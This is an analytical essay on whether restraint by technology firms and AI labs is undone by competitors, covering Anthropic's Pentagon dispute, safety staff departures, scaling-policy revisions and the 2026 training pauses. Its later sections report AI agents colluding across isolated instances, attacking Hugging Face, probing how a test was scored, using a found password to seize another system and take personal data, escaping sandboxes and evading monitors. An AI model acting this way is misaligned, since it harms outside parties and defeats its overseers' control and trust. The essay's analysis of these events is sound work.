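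IBM's decision probably influenced the other two, since all three acted within four days. They were large companies with reputations to protect and very little police revenue to lose. Suppliers that depended on the police did not follow. Not all the companies that abstained kept doing so. In 2023 IBM took a British government contract for a biometrics system that includes face matching, which it said was not mass surveillance. Axon, which makes police body cameras, promised in 2019 not to put face matching on them, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon cameras with face matching.

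The law restrained Clearview more than its competitors' example did. In 2022, the company agreed to stop selling database access to most private US companies to settle a lawsuit under an Illinois privacy statute.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Anthropic accepted military work in general, and its model Claude was already running on classified networks, but it ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

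Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label normally meant for firms with links to foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and a judge in California blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation.

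OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours of Trump's order. It said its contract also excluded mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it tightened the wording on surveillance after heavy criticism. Because OpenAI published only parts of the contract, outsiders can't tell whether its limits are weaker than those Anthropic had insisted on. By September the Pentagon was giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and xAI's chatbot, Grok.

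The government replaced Anthropic almost immediately and almost completely, because several companies sold similar models. Anthropic's refusal may still have affected the terms somewhat, because Altman had told his staff that he shared its two limits, and it would have been embarrassing to sign a contract that openly dropped them. The government also showed that it would punish a supplier for refusing, which makes the next refusal riskier.

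### From OpenAI to Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice-president of research, left the company at the end of 2020. His sister Daniela, Jack Clark and several other senior colleagues left around the same time, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the common claim that they left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He said they had their own idea of how to build AI safely, and that trying it out was more productive than arguing with somebody else's. This is his own account of his motives, and he gave it while Anthropic was competing with OpenAI for staff and customers.

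OpenAI soon hired another prominent safety researcher, Jan Leike, who came from DeepMind in January 2021 to lead its alignment work. His arrival suggests that the company could still find careful replacements for at least some of the people it had lost.

More importantly, AI now had another well-funded developer. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and, by its own account, kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. A year later, Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in *The Atlantic* that OpenAI's leaders had hurried because they heard a rumour that Anthropic was building a chatbot. If the report is right, Claude sped up the race before Anthropic released it. OpenAI would probably have released a chatbot fairly soon anyway, because it already had a suitable model and knew that other companies were working on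 chatbots. Anthropic's restraint delayed Claude's release by about a year, to March 2023, but hardly delayed the arrival of chatbots.

### The attempt to remove Sam Altman

OpenAI's board belonged to a non-profit that legally controlled the company and had no duty to make money for investors, an arrangement the founders intended to keep the mission ahead of profit. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and he returned within five days. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, had voted to dismiss Altman but then signed the letter. He left the board, as did Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had also voted for the dismissal.

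The evidence is mixed on whether Altman's firing was a failed attempt to slow AI down, as many people believed. Toner later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A law firm hired by OpenAI concluded that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not worries about safety or the pace of development. Toner had an interest in defending her decision, and the new board had an interest in reassuring investors. Toner had also clashed with Altman that autumn over a paper she co-wrote, which compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back.

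Whatever its motive, the board had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the dismissal last. OpenAI's staff could take their knowledge elsewhere, and many were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion. If the staff had gone to Microsoft, they would have done much the same work in a company without a non-profit board. That would have been a clear case of displacement, with an entire laboratory moving to escape a restriction.

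### Where the safety staff went

A few months before the crisis, OpenAI had set up a Superalignment team, under Leike and Sutskever, to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than humans. The company promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team and reassigned its remaining members.

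Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI that April, told *Fortune* in August that the number of people there working on long-term AI safety had dropped from about 30 to 16. These were estimates from a critic of the company, but they are consistent with the known resignations and suggest that OpenAI did not replace these people as readily as it had replaced Amodei's group.

Kokotajlo did change one thing at OpenAI. He had refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. When the journalist Kelsey Piper exposed these agreements, OpenAI released former employees from them and let them keep their shares, so later critics risked less by speaking out.

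Most of the well-known people who left kept working on advanced AI. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks. Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which says its first product will be a safe superintelligence. Investors valued the company at $32 billion in 2025. These moves affected which labs employed careful people more than how many worked in the field.

When careful staff move from one AI lab to another, they can raise or lower the overall risk of disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two labs each have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that the move cuts the risk to 5 per cent at the new lab but raises it to 20 per cent at the old one. If either lab can cause a disaster on its own, the chance that at least one does rises from 19 to 24 per cent. If only the lab that finishes first can cause one, the move reduces the risk as long as the new lab has more than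 a two-thirds chance of finishing first.

Others went on to check the labs from outside. Beth Barnes left OpenAI's alignment team and founded the group that became METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do and looks for signs of dangerous behaviour. In 2026 it examined both OpenAI and Anthropic from the inside, which no employee of either company could have done. Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on its readiness for AGI, left in October 2024 and later founded an institute to promote outside audits. Kokotajlo co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which competition leads to disaster, and Vice President Vance said he had read it.

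### The resignations of 2026

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. In March Caitlin Kalinowski, who led robotics at OpenAI, left over the company's agreement with the Pentagon. She thought that surveillance without a judge's oversight and lethal weapons without human authorisation deserved more deliberation than they got. In early September a researcher left Anthropic before his shares had vested, warning that AI might wipe out humanity.

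Such a sacrifice is good evidence of sincerity, and better than an executive's essay. But none of the three resignations visibly changed what a company built. OpenAI kept its military contract after Kalinowski left. Amodei called for slower progress within days of the September resignation, but did not give it as a reason. The researcher may have affected public opinion more than he affected Anthropic, since newspapers around the world reported his warning.

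### A pledge to pause and its removal

Anthropic once promised to pause regardless of what its rivals did, with few exceptions. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 defined a series of AI safety levels, each with its own capabilities and required precautions. If a model was about to reach a level before the precautions were ready, Anthropic would stop training more powerful models until the precautions were in place.

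Even the first version of the promise allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A revision in October 2024 went further, allowing that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer was about to pass a dangerous threshold without adequate safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that its models would then add little to the danger.

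Anthropic dropped the pledge in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic also promised regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals. It might still delay development if it thought the risk of catastrophe was high, but only if it also had a significant lead. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors were racing ahead.

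This is the selection worry turned into company policy. It is also a very convenient conclusion for a company that had raised $30 billion from investors that month. Neither fact shows the reasoning is wrong, but Anthropic published no estimate of how quickly rivals would take its place or how much more dangerous they would be, the two quantities that mattered most in the worked example of careful developers leaving.

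Another weakness of the new condition is that if every lab adopted it, a lab would pause only when it was well ahead, and no lab would pause in a close race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when teams know the standings, close races are the most dangerous, so the policy would remove restraint when it is most valuable. This could be a reason for binding rules on every lab, and Anthropic said that some of its recommendations only made sense if others adopted them too.

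### What stopped in the summer of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They appeared mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Amodei wrote that they had sacrificed themselves for the group and attacked targets unrelated to their task. OpenAI did not realise its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

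OpenAI then paused part of its reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Heath (2026) reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed its own pause. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic's agents had also taken unauthorised action on the internet during tests. Mills and Sabin (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company had previously said it would not need to pause if its guardrails were followed.

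Anthropic gave more details of such incidents when it applied to list its shares. A testing partner had mistakenly left four of its models connected to the internet, which let them reach real computer systems in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). One model, working on a task that had no solution, found a stored password, took administrator control of another organisation's system, changed the system's settings and obtained someone's personal data.

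OpenAI paused again in September after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. This pause covered much more of the company's work than the first.

| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced in August | The Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | Two weeks, though its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
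| Anthropic, disclosed on 31 August | Unauthorised actions by its models during tests | Outside hacking tests and the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
| OpenAI, September | A research model reached the internet | Training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic, autumn | None, according to Anthropic | The main training run of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

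OpenAI used the September pause to test its defences by telling teams of AI agents to break out of their restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's account, in which some agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. They also found ways to communicate with agents they were supposed to be cut off from. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws, tightened its network and found no route that agents could easily exploit while evading its monitors.

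That last claim needs some caution. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reviewed OpenAI's systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had repaired everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI had also warned more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

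OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The company had planned to release it in October as the successor to the flagship it brought out in early September.

### Anthropic's delay

The fourth pause differs from the others because Anthropic says no incident caused it. Amodei wrote that the company delayed its next model "proactively", to hold itself to a higher standard. In its filing for investors, Anthropic had already described a delay of more than a month, probably the same one, and said the purpose was to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

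A company that lists its shares can be sued over misleading statements in its filing, so the filing is a somewhat better guide than an essay. Protecting the model weights also bears directly on the worry about who keeps building, because anyone who steals them gets a frontier model without its developer's precautions. The two explanations can both be true, but preventing theft serves Anthropic's commercial interests as much as public safety.

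Anthropic had also put off fully deploying one frontier model inside the company. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that it had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The Straits Times reported that the delay in training let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and that these teams found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. The total doesn't show how serious the issues were. Still, if the figures are right, both companies put at least some of the time they gained into safety work, which is what advocates of slowing down want from a pause.

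The delay was still in effect at the start of December. Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

### Did rivals gain ground?

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its September pause came at a "real competitive cost", but OpenAI gave no figure. Anthropic warned in its filing that pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors. Companies list nearly every possible risk in such filings so that shareholders can't sue them later, and Anthropic's list ran to about 94 pages, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic expects either outcome.

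Investors did not seem worried by the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on 30 November, the day Amodei explained it, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Shares would not normally rise like that if investors expected rivals to overtake Anthropic during those six weeks, although other news could have moved the price, and investors had already learned of a delay from the filing.

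The summer pauses were short, and OpenAI and Anthropic held back at roughly the same time, so neither gained much on the other. In the autumn, Google released four Gemini 4 models while Anthropic was delaying its next model and OpenAI had shelved a release. Google may have won customers as a result, but its models had probably been in development for months, so their release is not evidence that Google sped up because the others had slowed down.

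A gain for Google would also not confirm the selection worry, because Google is not obviously less careful. It has a large safety team, and Hassabis had supported the direction of Amodei's proposals. A better test would be whether xAI, Meta or Chinese developers caught up during these months and tested their models less. Nobody has published such a comparison.

The pauses were also small compared with the acceleration around them. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the increase came from AI's help with the work. At double speed, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make as much progress in a year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the previous year's pace. Anthropic did not stop all work, so it could lose a little ground to a rival that never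 paused and still be moving far faster than in 2025.

These events are weak evidence about a long pause, because a rival can do little with an unexpected gap of 11 days. If Anthropic stopped for two years, competitors could hire its staff, take over its customers and rent the computers it no longer needed. The pauses do count against the stronger claim that a frontier lab can't stop even briefly without losing its place.

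AI labs know little about one another. OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, restraint is fragile under those conditions. OpenAI has decided to publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, although it regards the figures as commercially sensitive. If other labs did the same, each could see roughly how fast the others were progressing, but not what safety standards they followed.

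### Stay at the frontier or stay out?

People who build a technology they consider dangerous usually justify it by the selection worry, but Amodei makes a broader argument in his November essay. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI, and that a careful company can change how all of them build it. The company can publish safety methods for others to copy, and it can attract good staff with its practices, which pressures competitors to adopt similar practices. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

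His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, but he gives no names or numbers. The dates of safety policies offer some independent support. OpenAI published a framework similar to Anthropic's three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind published one five months after that. But Britain had asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its November 2023 summit, so government pressure is another likely cause.

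Amodei writes that a leading company can pull others upwards with more force, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) built on this concession in his reply, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He argued that Anthropic's rush towards superintelligence leads others both to copy its precautions and to rush themselves. Since he considers even Anthropic's precautions woefully inadequate, he thinks the harm outweighs the benefit. He also suspected that some job candidates praise a practice merely to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of what attracts staff.

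The two sides disagree mainly about quantities. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careless developer working alone would finish in year 10 with a 30 per cent risk of disaster. A careful developer with a 10 per cent risk then enters, and competition brings the finish forward to year 8. If each is equally likely to win, the average risk falls to 20 per cent, but safety researchers lose two years. The entrant has made things worse only if those two years would have cut the careless developer's risk by more than about 20 per cent a year. If competition brings the finish forward by five years instead of two, that threshold drops to about 8 per cent a year.

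The race to the top would make the entrant look better than this, because it also lowers the careless developer's risk. But a new company can also draw in more investors, give rivals a reason to spend more and teach them techniques that make AI more capable. The clearest sign that Anthropic has had such an effect is the story about ChatGPT's launch, which rests on a single report of what OpenAI's leaders were thinking.

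Mowshowitz argues that a company can race to the top from second place. Amodei agrees in a footnote that this works to some extent, though less powerfully than from the lead. If American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, as he says, a company that deliberately stayed a few months behind could still study models almost as advanced as the best. It would lose some influence and probably a lot of revenue, but it would put less pressure on the leader. Anthropic came close to this strategy in 2022, when it chose not to release Claude. A year later it told investors, in a document that TechCrunch obtained, that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

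Both companies say they would stop under some conditions. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's explanation of the delay, Altman and Brockman called it imperative to keep building smarter AI, but wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. Anthropic's 2023 pledge was more specific, tying a halt to named capabilities and missing safeguards, but the company withdrew it within two and a half years.
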